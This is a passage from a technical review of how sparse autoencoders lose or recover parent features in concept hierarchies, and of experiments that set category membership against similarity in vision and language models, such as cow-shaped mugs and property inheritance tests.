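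The held-out families matter more because the original test failed. Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction about how often a family's members share the same strongest feature, expecting a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41. They traced the reversal to family size and afterwards developed the gap measure, which uses a different method to find the common direction in each of the two layers. The correlation was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

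Adding a family's direction to Pythia's activations at layer 6 made the parent word slightly more likely, and subtracting it made the word less likely. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect (0.0523), so the experiment provides no evidence of a parent feature separate from its children.

### Designs that keep the parent

Since the usual objective rewards a gap in the parent, several designs change the objective or the order in which features can fire.

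**Matryoshka SAEs**, in the version by Bussmann and colleagues (2025), nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest might contain the first few hundred features, and the next the first few thousand. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, and the loss adds up all their errors. Suppose "dog" belongs to the smallest dictionary and "corgi" doesn't. If "dog" doesn't fire on a corgi, the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of d + c and has an error of 2. If "dog" fires, the error is 1. Leaving "dog" off therefore saves one active feature but adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above 1.

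**Matching-pursuit SAEs**, introduced by Costa and colleagues (2025), choose features one at a time. At each step, the feature that best matches the input fires, its contribution is subtracted, and the next feature is matched to the remainder. Once "dog" has fired on a corgi, only c remains. This procedure alone does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary already contains the combined vector d + c, that feature matches a corgi better than "dog" does (1.41 against 1), so it fires first and leaves no remainder. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the language model GPT-2 small in which matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. Matryoshka SAEs did better than TopK on both.

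**The hierarchical SAE** builds the tree into the architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which "corgi" is the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for corgis among dogs. Their SAE processes an activation as follows:

1. A top-level dictionary picks its k most active features, such as "dog".
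2. Each of these calls a small dictionary of its own, which looks at the activation in a space of only four or eight dimensions. The small dictionaries of inactive parents never run.
3. In each small dictionary, only the most active child fires.
4. The reconstruction adds up the parents and their children.

A child thus cannot fire without its parent, and it does not count toward the top-level budget. The loss also includes a small penalty for the reconstruction error of the top level alone, so a parent has to help reconstruct the input as well as switch on its children. *Digging Deeper* uses a similar design that allows several children of one parent to fire.

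The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B more accurately than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. It also had fewer duplicate features for different languages. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with the eight strongest for its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

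### Why firing together is not enough

Researchers often count feature A as the parent of feature B if A is nearly always active when B is. Cao and colleagues show that this test can find false parent-child pairs. One feature in their SAE fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, but the test counted it as the parent of many rarer features. Another fired on words about time, such as "today" and "weekdays". Its apparent children included two reasonable ones, but also a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature happened to fire weakly on those words.

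They therefore add a reconstruction condition. A linear probe trained to detect when the child fires gives a direction for the child's concept, and the decoder vectors of both parent and child must point towards it. The score is the smaller of the two vectors' dot products with this direction. For a corgi, the concept direction is (d + c)/√2, and its dot products with d and c are both 0.71. The time feature would contribute almost nothing to the direction for "Republican", so that pair would score close to zero.

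The Tree SAE gives each feature at most one parent, from an earlier layer, and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Training does not use the probe. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the features up to each layer must reconstruct the input without the later ones, which pushes parents towards their children's concepts. The SAE periodically moves unused children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

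In GPT-2 small, many more of the Tree SAE's parent-child pairs met both conditions than pairs from the other designs did, while its absorption was about the same as for Matryoshka SAEs. Sibling features fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they were not copies. The comparison somewhat favours the Tree SAE because its training encourages the two conditions used to judge it. Some of its pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and it had more features that never fired than the other SAEs did.

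### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria that a hierarchy of features should satisfy and ways to measure them without a reference hierarchy such as WordNet.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Features are interpretable | Similarity of the images that activate a feature |
| Parents are more abstract than children | Whether the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
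| Siblings are related | Similarity between the average images of a parent's children |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this holds when both fire |
| Parents are usually refined | How often an active parent has an active child |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

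They applied these measures to six types of SAE, trained on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. For every type except the hierarchical SAE, they had to construct the hierarchy after training, by linking features according to how often one fired when the other did. The table shows the scores for the CLIP hierarchies, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
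|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Fixed groups of features (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | None | None |

Most of the hierarchies were therefore shallow. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE that uses one dictionary and reconstructs each input under several sparsity limits. Even in that SAE, features became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels. The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy because similar features rarely fired together.

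Some of the learned groups make sense and others reflect the training data. One parent feature covered many kinds of bird and also angels, probably because both have wings. Another, "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look different but share a word in the captions that CLIP learned from. In the bird hierarchy, "chicken" had roosters, hens and eggs below it. Grandien and colleagues count a specific aspect of something as its child. An egg is not a kind of chicken, so their hierarchies include relations other than class inclusion.

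The study also identified a "soft" form of absorption, in which parent and child both fire, but the parent fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. The dog example suggests how this can happen. An image that is clearly a dog but only somewhat like a corgi might have the activation d + 0.6c. A dictionary containing d and d + c reconstructs this with 0.6 of the combined feature and 0.4 of "dog". The more the animal looks like a corgi, the less active "dog" becomes, until it stops firing. Matryoshka SAEs reduced the hard form of absorption but remained prone to the soft one, and so did the hierarchical SAE, which requires a parent to be active when its child is, but at any strength.

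These results probably understate absorption. If a parent doesn't fire on most of the inputs that activate its child, the two rarely fire together, and the procedure that constructs the hierarchy may not link them. The averages would then leave out the worst cases. The procedure also relies on the kind of co-activation that Cao and colleagues found unreliable. When Grandien and colleagues linked features in a different way, the main comparisons between SAEs stayed the same.

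### Whether the network or the SAE lost the parent

For "short", the parent was missing from the SAE but present in Gemma. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer evidence that this may be common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two fixed embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and looked for known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species.

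The feature for items beginning with "a" shows what changed. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of items on which this feature fired.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The larger SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". The decoder vector for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times a direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a", much like the combined corgi vector. In still larger SAEs, the "a" feature recovered. Across all three hierarchies, features at every level were on average easiest to find in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

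The initial loss also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones. Because the network was the same throughout, the SAE's settings must have caused both the loss and the recovery. These results also fit Peng and colleagues' theory that a network has a fixed set of basic features, and that a large enough SAE with a suitable limit on active features recovers both parents and children.

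Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem, and they had found more absorption in wider SAEs. The two studies are hard to compare directly. Chanin's main SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features and worked on single tokens in Gemma's hidden layers, while Peng's had up to twice as many and worked on vectors for whole texts. Peng's main score, F1, can also improve while some members remain absorbed. It is therefore still unclear whether the parent features return in the hidden layers of language models.

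Besides sparsity, the shape of an SAE's features limits which concepts it can pick out. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when features with a ReLU encoder can pick it out. Each such feature has a flat boundary. If the corgis lie in the middle of the other dogs, no single feature can separate them, but a combination of features that must all fire may enclose them. If another dog lies directly between two corgis, no such combination works either, because if the region where all the features fire contains both corgis, it also contains everything between them. The network could still distinguish corgis in another way, such as with a curved boundary in a later layer, even though the SAE has no feature or combination for them.

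A missing "animal" feature is thus weak evidence that the network doesn't represent animals. Researchers can investigate such a case as in the test on "short", by training a probe for the class directly on the activations and then checking whether removing the probe's direction changes the network's output. If it does, and the probe also works on branches left out of its training data, the network represents the class and the SAE failed to capture it.

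### Finding a hierarchy or imposing one

A hierarchical SAE always returns a hierarchical dictionary, just as agglomerative clustering always returns a tree. Grandien and colleagues trained one that had 361 parents with 16 children each in every run. Its architecture allowed children to fire only when their parents did, so that pattern is not evidence about the network.

A fairer test is whether child features mean something more specific than their parents, since the architecture does not guarantee this. Muchane and colleagues give convincing examples from text, such as a marriage feature with children for divorce and engagement. They also report a parent for the San Francisco Bay Area with Stanford as a child, though Stanford is a place within the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area. On images, Grandien and colleagues found that parents were almost never more abstract than their children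 and that many children had no clear interpretation. The results may differ because of the data or because of how each group judged the features, since Muchane and colleagues relied mainly on examples for this point.

SAEs without a built-in tree provide better evidence that some hierarchy comes from the network. Grandien's TopK SAE was not designed to arrange its features in levels, yet about a third of them formed groups in which the children were related to one another and more specific than the parent. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from their largest SAE for one of the two models. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Coltrane is a jazz musician, not a type of jazz, so the chains seem to follow topics as much as classes.

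For SAE designs that build in a tree, a useful control would be to train the same SAE on an untrained copy of the network, or on artificial activations with the same number of features but no nesting. Any coherent families of features in these controls would have to come from the inputs or the SAE. If such families appeared only with the trained network, there would be a much stronger case that the SAE had found them in the network.

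## Tests that set category membership against similarity

A probe for "animal" may succeed on branches of the animal hierarchy that were left out of its training data, and an autoencoder may have a feature that fires on every animal, just because animals resemble one another. To distinguish category membership from similarity, researchers need items that resemble members of one category but belong to another, such as a mug shaped like a cow.

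### The cow-shaped mug

Crossing membership with appearance gives four kinds of item.

| | Looks like an animal | Doesn't look like an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Is an animal | Cow | Adult coral |
| Isn't an animal | Cow-shaped mug | Ordinary mug |

If a network represents only class, the cow mug should lie near the ordinary mug and far from the cow, and the reverse should hold if it represents only appearance. Both hypotheses put the cow far from the ordinary mug, so that distance can't be used to distinguish them.

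Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used three of the four kinds. They assembled nine sets, each with an animal, an ordinary object, and an object of the same type made to look like the animal (such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring). The 27 pictures form 351 pairs. The two hypotheses make the same prediction for 189 pairs and opposite predictions for the 162 that pair a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object, so their predictions are almost uncorrelated (0.07).

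People arranged the pictures by similarity. The researchers computed dissimilarity matrices from these arrangements and from the last-layer representations of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet's narrow labels, and correlated each matrix with the two ideal matrices.

| | Correlation with class | Correlation with appearance |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
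| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

The second column matters as much as the first. A layer that placed every lookalike halfway between the animals and the objects could reach 0.73 on both measures. VGG-19 instead grouped the lookalikes with the objects. Brain scans showed the opposite pattern. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, the response to the cow mug was more like the response to the cow than the response to the ordinary mug, even while people in the scanner were reporting that the cow mug was not a living animal.

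Both networks represented the cow mug as closer to the cow than to the other animals, so the resemblance had some effect. That effect was much smaller than the effect of whatever the mug shared with other objects.

The shared property need not be the class "inanimate". The last layer holds one score per ImageNet label, so two pictures lie close together if the network would give them similar labels. A cow mug may therefore lie near other mugs because the network would label it a mug. The materials may also matter, since ceramic and metal look different from fur. In both networks, class mattered more than appearance in every layer, including the early ones, which mostly respond to simple visual features. The difference was largest in the last layer, so later processing probably added to it, but an untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

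The fourth kind of item would help too, because a network that rejects the cow mug may still be relying on appearance. It may require fur and a natural setting as well as a head and legs. If it also grouped the coral with the cow, appearance would be a much less likely explanation.

### Which training changes the result

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to make networks group lookalikes with animals, as the visual cortex does. They tested versions of AlexNet, and the image half of CLIP, on 99 pictures, 33 of each kind. The table gives average distances, scaled so that 1 is each network's average over all pairs.

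| Training | Lookalike to animal | Lookalike to ordinary object |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, then animals against objects, with no lookalikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, then animals against objects, with lookalikes labelled as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, then animals against objects, with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Images with altered textures | 1.17 | 0.81 |
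| CLIP, images with captions | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The second row bears most directly on superordinate classes. This network learned the labels "animal" and "object" from ordinary examples, and then treated lookalikes as objects. It has only two outputs, so the distance between two pictures reflects little more than whether the network gives them the same label. If it classified the ordinary pictures correctly, the figures imply that it classified about four fifths of the lookalikes as objects. Explicitly labelling lookalikes as objects produced almost the same distances, so the ordinary examples had been nearly enough to teach the network this grouping.

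Training on images with altered textures pushes a network to rely on shape, yet it hardly changed the distances, so texture alone probably doesn't explain why networks group the cow mug with mugs. Shape might still contribute, because a cow-shaped mug has a handle and an opening. Training on more everyday categories and adding recurrent connections also made little difference. A separate evaluation of a varied set of models in a 2024 competition found that they too grouped items like the cow mug with objects.

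CLIP was the exception and placed the lookalikes midway, which may mean it represents both what they are and what they look like. A captioning model built on CLIP mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine original lookalikes, although one caption described a large owl sitting on a table.

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether CLIP's representations distinguish real members of a category from lookalikes. They collected about 1,200 images from 16 categories, including dogs, spiders, cars and houses. Some showed the real thing and others showed toys, statues, drawings or chance resemblances. They held out one category at a time. In each of the other 15, they subtracted the average representation of the real images from that of the lookalikes, then averaged the 15 differences. This direction sorted the held-out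 category's images into real and lookalike with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the best pair of text prompts. Combining the direction with a single prompt raised accuracy to about 95 per cent.

These scores are a little high because the researchers reported the best of several thresholds, but the direction does carry over to new categories. It is less clear what the direction represents. It applies to cars as well as dogs, so it isn't a direction for animals. It may track whether a picture shows the thing itself or a depiction of it, and partly the style of the image.

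### Cue conflicts and swapped backgrounds

Another design builds the conflict into a single image. In the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, a picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, the usual score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture count the answers that match each cue.

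This score is weak evidence about how a network represents superordinate classes. A cat and an elephant are both animals, so the broad class is the same whichever answer the network gives. A cat with the texture of a clock would combine two broad classes, but the test would still set similarity in shape against similarity in texture, and neither answer would show that the network had gone beyond appearance. The score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network that gave 60 shape answers, 40 texture answers and 900 others would have a shape bias of 60 per cent. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* notes that in some of the images the "texture" carries the outline of the object it came from. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which reports a vision model with a nearly human preference for shape, repeats a caution from Burgert and colleagues that a preference for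 a cue under conflict doesn't establish that a network relies on it.

Background swaps come closer to testing category membership against similarity. ImageNet-9 merges ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as bird, reptile, insect and wheeled vehicle. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes two of its versions. Mixed-Same puts an object on a background from another picture of the same broad class, and Mixed-Rand puts the same object on a background chosen without regard to class. For a classifier with the original 1,000 labels, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the labels within each broad class.

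*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for three ways of training on images and text. The last column below subtracts the first drop from the second, which removes the damage from cutting and pasting and leaves the effect of a background that doesn't fit the class.

| Training method | Drop, Mixed-Same | Drop, Mixed-Rand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 points | 17.21 points | 11.26 points |
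| InfoNCE | 6.57 points | 18.67 points | 12.10 points |
| SigLIP | 7.03 points | 18.09 points | 11.06 points |

With all three methods, accuracy on a broad class therefore differs by about 11 or 12 points depending on the setting. LeVLJEPA has the smallest drops, but not the smallest difference. The test used a linear classifier trained on ordinary pictures, so some of the reliance on backgrounds may come from that classifier rather than the representation. Also, most of the nine classes are kinds of animal. A reptile on an insect's background is usually still an animal in a natural scene, so the results could understate how much recognizing an animal depends on the setting.

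Any change of background has some effect, so these tests need another control. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses 23,176 composite pictures of birds to compare swaps between land and other backgrounds with swaps within one type. In three CLIP-like encoders, changing the type moved the gap between the classes' scores 1.39 to 1.67 times as far as a change within the type. Much of the movement therefore did not depend on the type of background. But changing the type always affected accuracy as expected, lowering it when a bird left its usual surroundings and raising it when a bird returned to them.

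### A wug is a robin

Experimenters can remove the effect of appearance more cleanly with language, because they can invent a member or property that is absent from the model's training data. People who learn that birds have a certain hormone tend to conclude that sparrows have it too, an inference psychologists call property inheritance.

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) introduces a new member of a familiar category and tests language models on a known property of that category. A model should assign a higher probability to "Therefore, a wug can fly" after "A wug is a robin" than after "A wug is a penguin". A harder version adds a distractor by stating that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and the model has to attribute flight to the wug. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models on animals, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

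| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known animals (robin or penguin) | 67.1% |
| New member | 68.9% |
| New member, distractor placed first | 59.2% |
| New member, distractor in between | 47.2% |

Similarity had a large effect. In the full set of known concepts, the best model scored 76 per cent when the wrong concept resembled the right one, such as a shark paired with a walrus for the property "is a mammal". The worst model scored 71 per cent when the wrong concept was random, such as a bottle.

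The score for new members looks fairly good, but inheritance doesn't fully account for it. If it did, a model that wrongly preferred the penguin to the robin would make the same mistake about the wug. When a model made the first mistake, it still answered correctly about the wug 41 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two answers were unrelated.

The distractor results are harder to connect with categories, because a model has to remember which invented word went with which animal to answer correctly. Robins and penguins are both birds, so the superordinate class doesn't help to tell them apart. GPT-J, with six billion weights, fell as much as 26 points below chance when the distractor came last, which suggests that it attributed the property to whichever animal was mentioned most recently. A model could represent birds very well and still make that error. The models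 are also old, the largest being versions of GPT-3, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Penguins, bees and a made-up property

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested models with an invented property. In a typical question, they told the model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are. They varied category membership and similarity independently, using 44 superordinate classes and 1,281 narrower ones. One of their two similarity measures was based on people's odd-one-out choices among objects. For this measure, they represented each class by the average of its members.

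| Similarity to "bird" | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Eagle (0.95) | Penguin (0.82) |
| Other things | Bee (0.92) | Cabinet (0.08) |

If only the class matters, the property should pass equally to the eagle and the penguin, and to neither of the others. If only similarity matters, it should pass more readily to the bee than to the penguin.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The scores below use the odd-one-out measure. "Correct" is the share of pairs for which the model favoured "yes" for a member or "no" for a non-member. The next column is the rank correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes". The last two columns are for the interventions described later.

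| Model | Correct | Correlation with similarity | Intervention, all pairs | Intervention, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The correlations overstate the role of similarity. Members are usually more similar to a class than non-members are, so a model that used membership alone would also produce a positive correlation. The four groups of pairs are more informative, because they show the effect of similarity separately for members and non-members. In both cases, high similarity raised the average probability of "yes", so similarity matters. But the average was mostly above 0.5 for both similar and dissimilar members, and rarely above 0.5 for non-members, except for similar non-members in Llama.

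This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on similarity alone. Rodriguez and colleagues divided the items for each class at the median similarity, so every non-member in the "high" group is more similar to the class than any member in the "low" group. A model that relied only on this measure would have favoured the bee over the penguin. The model they tested may still have used some other similarity that the measure misses. With the second measure, based on how words occur in text, the correlations fell to between 0.26 and 0.42.

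### Moving the answer from one question to another

The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for where the models compute whether one thing is a kind of another. Suppose the correct answer is "no" to a first question, about birds and orchids, and "yes" to a second, about birds and robins. The method learns a subspace of the activations at one layer and word. It copies the second question's values in that subspace into the first question's activations, leaves the other activations there unchanged, and runs the rest of the model. If the subspace encodes whether one thing is a kind of another, the answer should change to "yes". The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

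The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. As a control, the researchers trained the method to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and this version always scored lower.

Rodriguez and colleagues next tested the learned subspace only on the conflicting pairs: members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. The scores dropped by 17 or 18 points, although training had included all four kinds of pair. With the text-based measure, the drop was only 3 to 5 points. When they trained only on pairs for which class and similarity agreed, the learned subspaces followed similarity more than class. They conclude that class and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models.

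That conclusion may be stronger than the results support. The score compares the edited model's answer with the correct taxonomic answer, so it also falls when the model would have been wrong without the edit. Across all pairs, the intervention scores almost equal the models' ordinary accuracy. Suppose Llama answered 95 per cent of the agreeing pairs correctly. If half the pairs conflicted, its overall accuracy of 0.79 would mean that it got 63 per cent of the conflicting pairs right, which is exactly its intervention score on those pairs. The drop could then reflect the same effect of similarity that appears in the model's ordinary answers. Showing entanglement inside the model would require an intervention score clearly below its ordinary accuracy on the same conflicting pairs.

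### Similarity as part of the category

Even people may not have categories if a real category must be unaffected by similarity, as the usual reading of these experiments assumes. Rodriguez and colleagues cite experiments by Sloman (1998), whose subjects agreed that robins and penguins are both birds but were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins. The prototype and exemplar accounts both hold that people decide membership by similarity, so on either account a working category would produce this graded response.

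Brain responses also mix category membership with similarity. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical brain activity while people viewed objects that look like animals. The first responses closely resembled those to animals, and signals of what the object really was came later and were weaker. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) found that looking like an animal and seeming to be an agent each explained a separate part of how the visual cortex organizes its responses to animals.

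This reply is strong, but it doesn't show that every similarity effect is compatible with using categories. Sloman didn't test non-members, so we can't tell from his results whether people would extend a property of birds to bats. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the class might limit which things people extend a property to, while similarity affects how strongly they extend it within those limits. A system that works this way should favour the penguin over the bee, as most of the models did on average. If a model favoured the bee, it would be using similarity in place of the category rather than as part of it.

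Tests can also hold appearance almost constant. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used visual anagrams, single pictures that a person can see as either of two very different things. They varied whether people saw something animate while keeping nearly all the simpler visual features the same, and concluded that human vision represents animacy itself. The same pictures would make a good test for networks, since neither texture nor colour could explain a difference.

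### Beagle, but not dog

Degrees of similarity can reasonably inform guesses about an unknown property, but they should not affect set inclusion, because every beagle is a dog however odd it looks. Models that answer questions about images can break this rule. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested open models on about a million four-choice questions built from six taxonomies and four image collections. A model might recognise an anemone fish but fail to choose "vertebrate" for the same picture.

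The wrong options affect how hard such questions are. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) takes wrong options from the same taxonomy level as the correct answer and uses another model to find confusable ones, so the tested model can't succeed just by rejecting absurd answers.

A common score, which *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) calls hierarchical consistent accuracy, counts an image as correct only if the model is right at every level. With seven levels from kingdom to species and independent errors, 90 per cent accuracy at each level gives a score of 48 per cent. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model contradicts itself, because answers that are wrong but consistent also count as failures. For an image of a beagle, the consistent answers "tabby,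 cat, mammal" fail just as the contradictory answers "beagle, cat, mammal" do.

Dividing the score by accuracy at the narrowest level isolates the contradictions better. If a model names the species correctly for 60 per cent of images and gets every level right for 30 per cent, then it got some broader class wrong for half the images whose species it named correctly.

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the language model inside these systems, which often lacks the taxonomy even in text. Fine-tuning a system on their image questions improved its consistency more on text-only questions than on images. The image side also has a weakness, since among the models that Schwalbe and colleagues examined, those that recognized individual classes better tended to have trees that agreed less with hand-built hierarchies. The correlation was stronger than −0.45 for one hierarchy and weaker for two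 others.

A model may know that an anemone fish is a vertebrate and still answer wrongly because it fails to use that knowledge. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* found that putting the narrow class in the prompt made answers more consistent. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with versions of the same models further trained on images. The image-trained versions often did better on text questions that required a taxonomy. The two versions did not differ significantly in their taxonomic knowledge, but they did differ in how they represented questions containing a class and its member.

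Neither finding shows whether the contradictions depend on how closely an item resembles typical members of its category. One test would be to ask a model for the broad class of both typical and untypical members that it has already named correctly. If it rejected the label "fish" for seahorses and eels much more often than for trout, its classifications would depend partly on resemblance, even after it had identified the animal.
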